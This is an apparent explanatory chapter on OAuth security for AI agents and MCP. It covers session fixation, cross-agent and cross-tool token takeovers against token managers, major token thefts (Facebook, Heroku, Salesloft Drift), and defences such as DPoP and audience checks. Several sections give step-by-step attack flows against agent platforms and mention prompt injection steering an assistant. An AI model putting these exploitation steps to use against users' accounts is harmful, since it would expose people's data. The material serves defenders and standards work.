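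In OAuth 1.0, the client first asked the provider for a request token, a temporary string that identified the request. It then sent the user's browser to the provider with that token. Once the user had approved, the client exchanged the request token for an access token. In April 2009, OAuth's maintainers warned of an attack on this process. If Ana's assistant had existed then, the attack would have worked like this:

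1. The attacker logs in to his own account with the assistant and asks it to connect a calendar.
2. The assistant gets a request token and sends his browser to the calendar company's approval page. Instead of approving, he copies the link and sends it to Ana.
3. Ana sees the company's real page with the assistant's real name, and approves.
4. The attacker goes back to the assistant with the request token he saved. The assistant exchanges it and connects Ana's calendar to his account.

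According to the maintainers' advisory, quoted in CGISecurity (2009), the victim cannot detect the attack. It became known as session fixation, after an older attack in which the attacker tricks a victim into logging in under a session identifier the attacker already knows.

Willison (2009), in *23rd April 2009*, called the flaw "a show-stopper" and advised readers not to start an OAuth flow from an untrusted location until the maintainers had fixed the standard. Twitter temporarily switched OAuth off, and Yahoo and others made similar decisions, according to a Twitter statement quoted by Liquidmatrix Security Digest. Many providers shortened the life of request tokens to a few minutes, according to an Apache design document. This gave an attacker less time to get a user to click the link.

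In the repaired version, OAuth 1.0a, the provider creates a verification code when the user approves and sends it to the client through that user's browser. The client needs this code for the exchange, so the attacker's saved request token is no longer enough in step 4. The client also has to give its callback address in the signed request for the request token. Otherwise, the attacker could put his own address in the link and collect the verification code there.

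The revision still relied on the client to check that the browser delivering the verification code was the one that started the request. Ana's browser delivers the code to the assistant but did not start the request. If the assistant only looks up the request token, it will find the attacker's account and connect Ana's calendar to it.

Some software took much longer to change. Fedora released an updated Perl library in October 2009, six months after the warning, according to the security notice *perl-net-oauth* (2009). The developers of SimpleSAMLphp, a login package, were still dealing with the flaw seven years after the warning, according to their *Session fixation attack against the OAuth Request Token approval flow* (2016).

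### Request forgery and the state value

The same confusion can work in the other direction. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker makes the victim's browser send a request the victim did not intend. As in the PKCE downgrade attack, he can use such a request to deliver an authorization code for his own calendar to Ana's assistant. He can then read any appointments the assistant adds for her.

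The assistant can prevent this by making the `state` value unpredictable and comparing it with the one stored in the session of the browser that delivers the code. The attacker can get a valid `state` by starting his own request, but it will not match the one in Ana's session. So the assistant has to check that it issued the value to this browser, not just that it issued the value.

Most implementations appear to get the first part right. Zhou and colleagues found a missing, fixed or predictable `state` in only three of the 119 MCP servers they tested. However, they used a single client, Copilot in VS Code, which creates the `state` for its own requests. A server creates one only when it sends the user on to another company's service. They also judged the value from recorded traffic, which shows whether it looks random but not whether the client or server checked it against a browser session.

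Forty servers also used `state` to store routing information, such as the address to send the user to after a second authorization flow. Seven of the 119 servers accepted this information after the researchers had altered it. On one, which manages databases, an attacker could insert his own address, send the victim the link and receive the authorization code. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the routing information on the server and using `state` only as a random reference to it.

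### A client in two parts

The `state` check assumes that one program starts the request, receives the code and knows which user is logged in. Many agent platforms now divide this work. An agent that uses ten services needs tokens for all ten, for every user. Developers who don't want to store and renew these tokens can leave that to a token manager, a service that handles tokens for many agents at once. Microsoft, for example, runs one for agents built with its Copilot Studio.

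Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *Back to the Future*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, described how the two parts usually cooperate. If Ana's assistant used a token manager at `tokens.example`, it would connect her calendar like this:

1. The assistant sends the token manager its API key and identifiers for Ana and for the calendar.
2. The token manager creates an empty record, called a connection, for this combination of user, agent and tool. It returns the record's number and a link to the calendar company's login page, with a `state` value that points to the record.
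3. The assistant gives Ana the link, and she logs in and approves.
4. Her browser delivers the code to `tokens.example`. The token manager exchanges it and stores the token in the record.
5. When the assistant needs the calendar, it sends its API key and the record's number. The token manager either hands over the token or makes the request itself.

OAuth specifies the messages between the token manager and the calendar company, but not those between the assistant and the token manager, so each token manager vendor designs its own. A token manager could act as an authorization server toward the assistant, and both sets of messages would then follow OAuth. But the assistant would again have to store and renew tokens, which its developers wanted to avoid.

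Luo and colleagues examined seven token managers, two of them Microsoft's, and found 16 flaws:

| Attack | What goes wrong | Services affected | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-user session fixation | One user's token ends up in another user's account with the same agent | 5 | Check that the user who finishes is the one who started |
| Cross-user open redirect | The token manager forwards a code to an address the attacker chose | 1, in two places | Compare the address exactly |
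| Cross-agent client ID confusion | Consent for one agent also works for another | 3 | Give each agent its own `client_id` |
| Cross-agent, cross-tool takeover | The token manager sends one tool's code to another tool | 6 | Give each tool of each agent its own redirect URI, and check it |

Six of the seven services had a cross-user flaw, all seven had a cross-agent flaw, and six had a cross-tool flaw. The slides also give totals of 7, 9 and 6, but these count flaws rather than services, and the last two totals both include the same six takeover flaws. The researchers left two results open, so the true numbers may be higher.

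### The cross-user attack

Session fixation against a token manager closely resembles the 2009 attack. The attacker needs only an ordinary account with the assistant that Ana uses:

1. He asks the assistant to connect a calendar. The token manager creates connection 57 for him and returns a link containing `state=m3p7`.
2. He sends the link to Ana.
3. She sees her calendar company's real login page and approves. If she has approved this client before, the company may skip the approval page.
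4. Her browser delivers the code and `m3p7` to the token manager.
5. The token manager finds that `m3p7` belongs to connection 57, exchanges the code and stores Ana's token there.
6. The attacker asks the assistant what is on his calendar, and it reads him Ana's appointments.

The token manager issued the random `state` value, but nobody checks whether it belongs to Ana's browser session. The token manager cannot check this alone, because Ana is logged in at `assistant.example` and her browser does not send that site's cookies to `tokens.example`. PKCE does not catch the problem because the token manager both creates the verifier and later submits it, so the check passes no matter who opened the link. The issuer is also correct, since the code came from the calendar company.

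Issuing a new session identifier when the user logs in, the usual defense against older session fixation attacks, does not work here. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* that the OAuth session belongs to the attacker's account from the start, so there is nothing for a new identifier to replace.

In 2009 the flaw was in the standard, so the maintainers could publish one fix for everyone. In token managers, the flaw is in messages that no standard covers, so each vendor has to find and fix its own version. Vendors also may not learn from one another. Microsoft published a warning about session fixation in one of its token managers in 2018. When Luo and colleagues tested that service seven years later, it was secure against the attack, but five of the other six they tested were not.

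The 2026 study found 40 vendors vulnerable to the cross-user attack, including makers of ordinary apps. A phone app can have the same problem when its server acts as the OAuth client. The app opens the login page in a browser, where the user may not be logged in to the app's own service, and the server relies on a session identifier in the link to decide whose account to connect.

To find such apps, the researchers built a scanner that checks whether an Android app itself processes the returned code and `state`. If the app doesn't, the server probably accepts the response without checking the user's session in the app. The researchers tested the scanner on 27 apps that they had confirmed could link accounts. It found 20 of the 23 vulnerable apps and raised no false alarms.

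### Checking that the same user finishes

The repair adds a step before the token manager exchanges the code. When Ana's browser delivers the code, the token manager redirects the browser to a page at `assistant.example`, with a random value that identifies the request. The browser sends that site's cookies, which the assistant uses to check that Ana is logged in. The assistant then passes her user identifier, the random value and its API key to the token manager. The token manager created connection 57 for a different user, so it stops.

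Amazon adopted this method for Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for building agents, after Luo and colleagues demonstrated the attack there. By the time of the 2025 talk, two of the five services with the flaw had fixed it and a third was working on a fix.

The detour can create a new weakness, however, because the token manager now sends a code, or a value that stands for it, to yet another address. If the attacker can choose that address, he has an open redirect like those that had troubled OAuth for years. Luo and colleagues found this in two Microsoft products:

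- In Power Apps, an attacker could direct the code to a community site on a related Microsoft address, where he had planted a script that sent it to him. The researchers showed that he could use this to steal Outlook emails.
- In Azure Logic Apps, he could direct the code to an outdated version of Microsoft's own callback page, which passed it to whatever page had opened the window.

Microsoft fixed both. The remedy is again exact matching, without wildcards, or a fixed address that nobody can change through the browser.

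The detour also has to lead back to the agent, which many people use inside a messaging app such as Slack or Telegram. A browser can open such an app, but it cannot easily pass information back to the agent in the conversation. Copilot Studio therefore shows a PIN in the browser for the user to copy into the chat. This stops an attacker who only gets Ana to click a link, but he could still try to persuade her to send him the PIN. Luo and colleagues want messaging apps to let the browser pass information back to the agent properly, so that users have no PIN to give away.

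An MCP server can have this problem too if it stores tokens for several outside services and sends users links to approve access. Arcade, which sells tools for connecting agents to services, proposed a way for MCP servers to send such links. It changed the proposal after Luo and colleagues reported the risk.

### Attacks between agents and between tools

Checking the user does not protect Ana from a malicious agent, because the token manager relies on the agent to report who is logged in. Anyone, including an attacker, can usually build an agent on these platforms.

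Client ID confusion exploits the ready-made integrations that token managers offer. To save developers from registering, a token manager may use a single `client_id` at the calendar company for every agent. When Ana approves her assistant, the company records her consent for that `client_id`. The attacker builds an agent on the same token manager and gets her to open its link. The company recognizes the `client_id` and may issue a code without asking her again. The token manager then stores a token for Ana's calendar under the attacker's agent. If each agent has its own `client_id`, the company can tell them apart and ask Ana about the new one.

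The cross-tool attack began on platforms that connect many services for the same user. At Black Hat in 2024, Luo, Wang and colleagues presented *One Hack to Rule Them All*, on attacks that linked accounts to the wrong users. They found 24 major platforms vulnerable, including ones for smart homes, voice assistants, workflow automation and AI plugins. *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (Luo, Wang and colleagues) explains that these platforms let outsiders publish tools in an open marketplace. A malicious tool could obtain a code that another service had issued. In Microsoft's case, an attacker could read a victim's Outlook emails through a flaw, CVE-2023-36019, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

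Token managers removed the need for a marketplace, since an attacker can create an agent and add his own tool to it:

1. The attacker sets up a tool whose login and token addresses are on his server, and sends Ana a link to connect it.
2. The token manager records that this flow is for the attacker's tool. His server forwards her browser to the calendar company's real login page, using the `client_id` of her assistant.
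3. The calendar company sends the code to the token manager's callback address, which all agents and tools share.
4. The token manager consults its record and sends the code to the attacker's server.
5. The attacker starts his own session with Ana's assistant and inserts the code, which gives him access to her calendar.

This is a form of the mix-up attack in which the client confuses two tools. Luo and colleagues demonstrated it on Copilot Studio against an agent that only members of one organization could use. The attacker could not log in to the agent himself, but after a member clicked once, he entered it under that member's identity and could use the data and tools available to them. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

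Comparing issuers could prevent the attack, but few authorization servers send `iss`. The token managers Luo and colleagues studied also relied on server addresses entered by hand, so they had no trusted issuer to compare it with. Amazon instead gave every tool its own redirect URI by adding a random identifier to the end. If a code arrives at the calendar's redirect URI during a flow that began with the attacker's tool, the token manager rejects it.

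### The draft update to OAuth's security guidance

Luo and colleagues took their findings to the IETF, where two of them are co-authors of the draft by Würtele and colleagues. The draft, listed as the IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026), would extend the current guidance (BCP stands for "best current practice"). It contains rules against three of the attacks:

- For session fixation, the client must ensure that the user who starts a flow also completes it, and must check this before it exchanges the code. If the client needs a further redirect to reach the user's session, an attacker must not be able to control where that redirect goes.
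- For cross-tool takeovers, the client must generally use a different redirect URI for each connection context, meaning a combination such as an agent and a tool. It must also check that the code arrived at the right one.
- For consent shared between agents, a token manager must either use a separate registration for each agent at each authorization server or show its own consent page that identifies the agent.

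If each agent registers separately, Ana sees at most one consent page, but the agent's developers have to register with every service. If the token manager shows its own consent page instead, developers avoid that work, but Ana may have to approve twice. The draft treats applications run by the same organization as one agent for this purpose, so a company can share a registration among its own programs.

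The IETF's OAuth working group published its first version of the draft on December 1, 2025, according to the IETF's *I-D Action* (2025). The July 2026 version is still a working document and expires on January 7, 2027, unless the group renews or replaces it. It still contains reminders to finish the list of terms and the acknowledgments. Its rules would specify what vendors' token managers have to check, but not a common format for the messages between agent and token manager. Each vendor would still have to design its own format and test it for these attacks.

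## Bearer tokens and what a thief can do with them

The checks on addresses, clients, issuers and users all happen before Ana's assistant receives its access token, `T9x4`. After that, the calendar server accepts the token from anyone who sends it. The server still checks the token's expiry, audience and scope, but a thief's request passes those checks just as the assistant's does. The thief doesn't have to log in, so he doesn't need Ana's password or the code on her phone.

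### Where tokens leak

Every program that handles a token can leave a copy behind. A server that logs incoming requests also logs their `Authorization` headers unless its developers filter them out. In 2022 GitHub found readable access tokens in its internal logs for npm, the package registry it owns. According to GitHub's *npm security update* (2022), the logs also contained a few passwords, and only GitHub employees could read the logs.

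A token in a web address is more exposed, because the browser saves the address in its history and may send it to the next site. The 2012 standard for bearer tokens discouraged putting them in web addresses but still allowed it, while MCP forbids it.

Tokens also leak from users' computers. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy saved passwords, cookies and keys and send them to criminals, who trade collections of them. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes collections that include API keys and session tokens for AI services. Anyone who has these can use the accounts without logging in.

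An infected computer usually exposes one person's tokens, while a break-in at a company that connects many customers to other services can expose thousands. Such a company is also harder to protect than the service that issued the tokens. The issuer's authorization server only has to recognize a token, so it can store a hash and discard the original. The connecting company, as the client, has to send the token, so it must be able to recover the original, and even if it encrypts its database, its servers need the key. GitHub doubted that its own systems were the source of a large token theft in April 2022 because, according to its *Security alert* (2022), it does not store the tokens in usable form.

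### Three large thefts

That theft, an earlier one at Facebook and a later one at the software company Salesloft are well documented, mostly by the companies involved.

| | Facebook, 2018 | Heroku and Travis CI, 2022 | Salesloft's Drift, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the tokens | Web pages, through a bug | A Heroku database, at least for Heroku's tokens | Drift's cloud environment |
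| First known misuse | September 14 | April 8 | August 8 |
| Tokens revoked | By September 27 | April 16, for Heroku's | August 20 |
| Known scale | About 30 million people | Dozens of organizations | Over 700 organizations potentially affected |

Facebook's "View As" feature let people see their own profile as somebody else would. *Security Update* (Rosen, 2018) attributes the theft of access tokens to three bugs. First, the page wrongly offered a tool for uploading a birthday video. Second, since July 2017, that tool had been creating an access token with the permissions of Facebook's mobile app. Third, the tool created the token for the person whose view the user had selected, and left it in the page's HTML. An attacker could therefore select a friend, copy the friend's token, log in as the friend and repeat the process with the friend's friends.

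The attackers automated this. *An Update on the Security Issue* (Rosen, 2018) gives Facebook's final count. The attackers first took the tokens of about 400,000 people, then used some of those people's friend lists to reach about 30 million. They obtained contact details for 29 million of them and, for 14 million, also saw information such as recent searches and the last ten places the person had checked in.

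Facebook investigated an unusual rise in activity for 11 days before recognizing an attack, then fixed the bug and reset the tokens in two more days. As a precaution, it reset the tokens of 90 million accounts. Rosen (2018) told developers in *Facebook Login update* that this also forced people to log in again to other apps that use Facebook Login. Facebook could move fast once it recognized the attack because it had issued all the tokens itself.

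In 2022, GitHub tokens belonging to customers of Heroku and Travis CI were stolen. Heroku runs its customers' programs and can fetch the code from their GitHub accounts, and Travis CI tests code from GitHub. On April 7, an attacker copied the Heroku customers' GitHub tokens from a database. Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review* traces the break-in to another token, for an automated Heroku account, which the attacker had found in an archived code repository.

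The attacker used the stolen tokens to list each user's organizations, then picked interesting ones and copied their private code. GitHub noticed on April 12, after somebody entered npm's systems with an Amazon cloud key that had apparently been stored in npm's private code. At first GitHub believed the attacker had not reached any user account data. Six weeks later it reported that a stolen backup contained the usernames, email addresses and password hashes of about 100,000 npm users from 2015.

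GitHub told Heroku about the theft on April 13. Heroku finished revoking its customers' GitHub tokens three days later and kept the GitHub connection switched off until May 25, so customers could not deploy code from GitHub through Heroku's dashboard for more than five weeks (Heroku, 2022). Such a long disruption for customers gives a company a reason to hesitate before revoking every token.

Travis CI's *SECURITY BULLETIN* denies that anyone reached its customers' repositories and says the attacker took only a key that connected Heroku with Travis CI. GitHub, however, had "high confidence" that the attacker used tokens issued to Heroku and to Travis CI to download private code. GitHub is better placed to know because the requests went to its servers, but it does not report the number of victims for each company's tokens.

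Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. To record the conversations, it needs access to each company's account at Salesforce, which stores customer data. Attackers were inside Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens that gave Drift this access. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* quotes these findings from Salesloft, which had not explained how the attackers got into either system.

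*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers then exported large amounts of data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords and keys to other services. Salesloft at first believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. On August 28 Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organizations.

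One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reconstructed the attack from its logs (Cloudflare, 2025). The attackers first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12. They studied it for several days, counted the support cases and looked up how much data they could request. On August 17 they copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare heard about the theft on August 23, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. It then found 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers had pasted into the stolen cases, and replaced them all.

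Heroku and Drift each kept usable tokens for many customers in one place, while a bug at Facebook created new tokens on demand. In all three cases, the attackers could use the tokens for more than a week. This was partly because OAuth lets whoever holds a token send requests straight to the resource server, so the company that lost the tokens doesn't see the thief's requests. The resource server receives them, but they look like requests from a client that the user has approved. At npm and Cloudflare, the stolen data also contained other keys, so revoking the original tokens did not undo all the damage.

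### An AI agent platform in 2026

In June 2025, Context.ai, a small AI company, released a workspace where AI agents help build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could connect it to their Google accounts. On April 19, 2026, the company acknowledged in its *Security Update* (2026) that a break-in had affected some of these users.

Trend Micro traces the incident to an infostealer infection at Context.ai around February. The attackers took tokens for users' Google accounts, including that of an employee at Vercel, which hosts websites. According to Vercel, they took over the employee's work account and used it to get into the company's systems. There they could read settings, where developers often keep passwords and keys, from a limited number of customers' projects. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* adds that the employee had approved "Allow All" permissions.

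The known victims are fewer than Drift's, but the arrangement is typical of agent platforms. Arcade explains that these platforms collect refresh tokens in a central store because the agent has to work while the user is away, and the developers often don't know in advance which tools it will need. Arcade sells an alternative, but the Drift and Heroku thefts support its point that one break-in at such a store reaches many victims.

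In November 2026, the software companies WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev also disclosed break-ins. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that hackers have been collecting access tokens for AI services so they can run AI models at other people's expense.

### How DPoP ties a token to a key

Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, standardized one kind of sender-constrained token in September 2023. The method is called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), and it makes a token useless without the client's secret key. If Ana's assistant and her calendar company supported it, they would proceed as follows:

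1. The assistant generates a key pair. It signs messages with the private key, which it never sends, and others check the signatures with the public key.
2. When it exchanges Ana's authorization code, it attaches a short signed statement, called a proof, that contains the public key.
3. The authorization server checks the signature and calculates a fingerprint of the public key, using the hash function SHA-256. It puts the fingerprint in the access token.
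4. The assistant signs a new proof for every request to the calendar and sends it along with the token.

The contents of the access token now look like this, with the fingerprint, shortened here, in the last line:

```
{ "aud": "https://mcp.calendar.example",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1796468600,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "u8Rd" } }
```

A request to the calendar has two headers where it used to have one:

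```
POST /mcp
Host: mcp.calendar.example
Authorization: DPoP T9x4
DPoP: (the signed proof)
```

Decoded, the proof for this request contains:

```
{ "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": (the assistant's public key) }

{ "jti": "p4w1",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://mcp.calendar.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1796465000,
  "ath": "c2Lm" }
```

The calendar server checks the signature with the public key in the proof. It calculates that key's fingerprint and checks that it matches the one in the token. It also checks that `htm` and `htu` match the method and address of the request, that the time in `iat` is recent, and that `ath` is a hash of this access token. It can store each proof's `jti`, a random identifier, and refuse any proof that repeats one.

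A thief who has only the token cannot produce a valid proof. If he makes his own key pair, its fingerprint won't match. If he also copies one of the assistant's proofs, for instance from a log, he can use it only briefly and only at the address it was made for. So a malicious server that receives Ana's token and a proof cannot use them at a different service.

OAuth 1.0 also had clients sign each request, but DPoP avoids the step that so many developers got wrong. The assistant sends the exact text it signed, so the server doesn't have to reconstruct it character by character. However, the signature covers less, because it includes the request's method and address but not its body.

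This gap is wider in MCP than in an ordinary programming interface, where reading an event and deleting one typically use different methods or addresses, so a proof for one does not work for the other. An MCP client sends all its tool calls with `POST` to a single address and names the tool in the body. Someone who copies the token and a fresh proof from a harmless request could therefore use them for a different tool call, if the token's scope allows it and the server does not check for repeated proofs.

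With mutual TLS, which RFC 8705 specified for OAuth in 2020, the client has its own certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key while setting up the encrypted connection. The authorization server puts the certificate's fingerprint in the token, and the resource server accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate. The client needs no proof for each request, and a thief who copies a request from a log cannot use it over their own connection.

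But many companies end the encrypted connection at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among their servers, and the load balancer must then reliably pass on the certificate details. A program inside a web page cannot choose a certificate for its connections. Mutual TLS therefore suits companies with a lasting relationship, such as Heroku and GitHub. After the 2022 theft, Heroku wrote that it intended to explore RFC 8705 with GitHub. DPoP suits programs that can set a header but don't control the connection.

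### Why most services still use bearer tokens

WorkOS, which sells login software, gives two main examples of DPoP. Bluesky requires it for every authorized request, and FAPI 2.0, a set of security rules for banking interfaces, accepts it as one of two methods. Bluesky designed its protocol recently and could require DPoP from the start, and banks have a strong financial reason to make the effort, but most services had neither advantage.

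DPoP arrived 11 years after OAuth 2.0, when providers already had large numbers of clients that sent bearer tokens. Switching requires the client to create and guard a key, the authorization server to put the key's fingerprint in tokens, and every resource server to check proof that the client holds the key. Valid requests can fail if the client's and server's clocks differ by a few minutes. Token Binding, an earlier effort that relied on the browser to manage the keys, became unlikely to be widely adopted when Google removed it from Chrome in 2018.

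A partial switch to DPoP can also give a false sense of security. A resource server that supports DPoP has to refuse a key-bound token that arrives without a proof, but an older server doesn't look for the fingerprint and treats the token as an ordinary bearer token. This lets a company upgrade its servers one by one, but a thief can still use a stolen token on any server the company hasn't upgraded.

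### Bearer tokens in MCP

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) still uses bearer tokens. Its authorization rules are based partly on the 2012 standard for bearer token usage and the OAuth 2.1 draft. According to its list of changes, the revision now requires a client to store its own credentials under the issuer that supplied them and forbids using them with another authorization server. This keeps an honest client from sending a credential to the wrong server, but it doesn't stop a thief from using one they have already stolen.

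WorkOS counts MCP among the specifications that recommend sender-constrained tokens, but a client and server can follow MCP without them. Developers have proposed adding DPoP to MCP's Python SDK as an option that both client and server would have to turn on. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026), a proposal by an eBay engineer, goes further. It would bind authorization codes, access tokens and refresh tokens to the client's key, including over connections that do not use HTTP, and it lists MCP as one use. It was an individual submission that the IETF had not adopted, and the May 2026 version expired on November 20.

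The main argument for requiring DPoP is that agents hold many tokens. An assistant that connects to dozens of services has dozens of tokens that could be stolen, and an agent platform has those of all its users. Requiring DPoP would also break fewer existing clients in MCP than it would have in OAuth in 2023, but the number grows every month that bearer tokens remain the default.

However, many MCP servers rely on login services that their operators did not build, and a strict rule requiring key-bound tokens would cut off any service that cannot issue them. The same problem keeps MCP from rejecting responses without `iss`. Small teams that run MCP servers would also have to write or install the code that checks these tokens, and Zhou and colleagues' tests suggest that many already miss simpler checks.

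The July revision created another obstacle. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents it as a way to run an MCP server on several machines without shared session data, so that any machine can answer any request. But to refuse a repeated DPoP proof, the machines need a shared list of the proofs they have accepted. Fett and colleagues concede that this strict check may not be feasible where servers share no data. Operators could rely on short time limits instead, but a thief could still substitute one tool call for another.

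MCP could let each server decide whether to require DPoP. The metadata file in which an MCP server lists its authorization servers already has a standard field for this, `dpop_bound_access_tokens_required`. A bank could set it while a weather service does not. Clients would need to support both bearer and DPoP-bound tokens for this to work, so requiring DPoP support only from clients would be a smaller step than requiring it from everyone.

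### What a key does not protect

DPoP protects against copied tokens, so it does not help when the assistant makes the harmful request. If a prompt injection causes the assistant to send Ana's appointments to a stranger, the assistant signs that request with its own key. DPoP also does not help if an attacker registers a client and gets Ana to approve it, because the token he receives is bound to his key. It might not have prevented the Facebook theft either. The site created tokens for the wrong person and delivered them to the attackers, so it might have bound them to the attackers' keys.

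The other limit is that a thief may take the key along with the token. An infostealer can copy both from Ana's disk if the assistant stores them as ordinary files. Many computers and phones have a chip that signs messages without revealing the key, and cloud companies offer similar services for servers. A program that controls the assistant can still use the chip to sign messages, but it has to keep running on Ana's computer. The calendar server can reject proofs signed in advance by requiring each proof to contain a fresh value chosen by the server.

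Storing the keys separately would probably have made the copied Heroku database useless by itself. Drift is harder to judge, because Salesloft had not explained how the attackers obtained the tokens. The attackers had entered its cloud environment and might have been able to request signatures there. But they sent requests to Cloudflare's Salesforce account from machines elsewhere, which would have been harder without a copy of the key. The stolen data also included Amazon keys and API tokens, which neither DPoP nor mutual TLS would have protected because they were not OAuth tokens.

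### Short lifetimes and revocation for long-running agents

A token that expires soon limits the damage without any new cryptography. A thief who copies only Ana's access token can use it for at most an hour. That is long enough for a fast theft, as the attackers at Cloudflare needed little more than three minutes to export the data. But they spent four and a half days preparing, and a one-hour limit would have ended their access during that time.

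Refresh tokens largely cancel this benefit, because a thief who has one can keep getting new access tokens. If the client has a secret, the thief must present that too, but a thief inside the client's systems may find it there. When Salesloft and Salesforce acted on August 20, they had to revoke Drift's refresh tokens as well as its access tokens.

Agents make long-lived access more common. Ana's assistant may check her calendar every morning for a year, and she cannot approve it each time. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, notes that agents' tasks can run for long periods and that the July revision explains how clients can request refresh tokens from OpenID Connect login services. Such a service may issue a refresh token only if the client requests the `offline_access` scope.

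OAuth's security guidance requires refresh tokens for public clients to be either sender-constrained or single-use. With single-use tokens, the authorization server issues a new refresh token at each renewal and cancels the old one:

1. A thief copies refresh token `R3m8` and uses it before the assistant does. He receives `R5k2`, and `R3m8` stops working.
2. The assistant later presents `R3m8`.
3. The server knows that two parties have a copy but cannot tell which is honest. It cancels `R5k2` too, and Ana has to log in again.

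This method, called rotation, detects the theft only after both the thief and the agent have used the token. If Ana's assistant is idle for a month, the thief can use the token undetected for that month. Rotation can also lock out a legitimate agent. If two copies of an agent renew the same token at once, or the reply with the new token gets lost and the agent tries again, the server receives the same token twice and treats it as stolen. An agent working overnight then stops until its user logs in, so developers have a reason to prefer refresh tokens that never change.

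Fast revocation avoids that problem, but somebody has to notice the theft first. In the Drift case, attackers used the tokens for at least ten days before anyone revoked them, so cutting the access token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes would have changed little. Even after revocation, a resource server that verifies signatures instead of looking tokens up will accept an access token until it expires. Fast revocation therefore works best with short-lived access tokens, because revocation only stops renewals and the tokens already issued work until they expire.

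After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing its Salesforce integrations' secrets every week, and it recommends restricting such connections to known network addresses. An address restriction could have blocked the attackers' requests to Salesforce while the tokens were still valid, unless the attackers could send them through Drift's own machines. It suits an agent that runs on company servers with fixed addresses. Ana's desktop assistant changes address whenever she takes her laptop to a café, so a key in the laptop's security chip would suit it better.

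Some tasks do not need standing access. If Ana asks the assistant to arrange one dinner, the assistant can request an access token without a refresh token, or ask the authorization server to revoke its tokens when the dinner is booked. OAuth has had a standard revocation request since 2013. Using it leaves fewer working tokens for a thief to steal, whatever kind the calendar company issues.

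## Tokens accepted by or forwarded to the wrong service

If Ana's assistant sends a token to a dishonest service, that service can try the token at other services, which may accept it if they don't check which service it was meant for. This problem first became widespread when developers began using OAuth to log people in, a purpose the standard did not cover.

### Access tokens mistaken for proof of login

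Many app developers wanted to let people log in with a Facebook account instead of a new password. A phone app would typically do it like this:

1. The user approves the app, and Facebook gives it an access token.
2. The app sends the token to its own server.
3. The server uses the token to ask Facebook for the user's ID.
4. Facebook returns the ID, and the server logs that person in.

Facebook's answer shows whose profile the token opens, but not which app received the token. Suppose Ana has also approved a quiz app run by an attacker, which gives the attacker a valid token for her profile. He sends that token to the first app's server in step 2 and gets into her account there.

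In the 2014 conference paper *OAuth Demystified for Mobile Application Developers*, Chen, Pei and colleagues measured how common the mistake was. Of 616 popular mobile apps, 149 used OAuth, and 89 of those used it incorrectly. The researchers separately examined 72 apps that logged people in through Facebook, and 61 of them (85%), including Instagram, were vulnerable to this attack. Twenty-two of the 61 developers acknowledged the report, and 11 had fixed the flaw by the time of the paper.

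The developers of one vulnerable app, Friendcaster, thought that Facebook tied each token to one app and checked this on every request. That was true of OAuth 1.0's signed requests, but not of bearer tokens. Facebook offered a similar safeguard as an option. The app's server sent a hash calculated from the token and the app's secret, and Facebook checked that the secret belonged to the app it had issued the token to. Only 11 of the 72 apps used this safeguard. One of those, Keek, ran the check on the user's phone, where an attacker could fake the result.

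The 2012 standard contains a warning about this attack. In *Explicating SDKs*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2013) say they reported vulnerable apps to the working group in June 2012 and proposed the first version of the warning.

OpenID Connect, finished in 2014, gives the client a separate credential for login, called an ID token. The authorization server signs it, and it contains fields like these:

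```
{ "iss": "https://login.calendar.example",
  "sub": "user-8120",
  "aud": "assistant-42",
  "exp": 1796468600 }
```

`sub` identifies Ana, and `aud` (audience) contains the `client_id` of the program that requested the login. The client must check that this `client_id` is its own. Ana's assistant would therefore reject an ID token issued to the quiz app, because its `aud` contains the quiz app's identifier. Wang and colleagues had already pointed out that an earlier Microsoft login token, which also identified the app, was unsafe if the app did not check that identifier.

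### How an access token gets an audience

An ID token is meant for the client, while an access token is meant for a resource server. RFC 8707, which the IETF published in 2020, lets the client specify which one:

1. The assistant includes `resource=https://mcp.calendar.example` in its authorization request and again when it exchanges the code.
2. The authorization server records that address as the token's audience, either in the token itself or in its own database.
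3. The calendar server compares the audience with its own address and rejects any token meant for another service.

Suppose that the calendar company's login service also issues tokens for a room-booking tool at `rooms.example`, which an attacker runs. Both services use the scope `calendar.read`, one for Ana's appointments and the other for the rooms' schedules. When Ana connects the booking tool, her assistant gets a token with these contents and sends it to the attacker:

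```
{ "iss": "https://login.calendar.example",
  "sub": "user-8120",
  "aud": "https://rooms.example",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1796468600 }
```

The attacker sends the same token to `mcp.calendar.example`. If the calendar server doesn't check the audience, it finds a valid signature, the right issuer, an expiry time in the future and the required scope, so it returns Ana's appointments. If it does check, it finds that the token is meant for `https://rooms.example` and rejects it. RFC 10070 applies the same principle to the signed statements that clients use to identify themselves.

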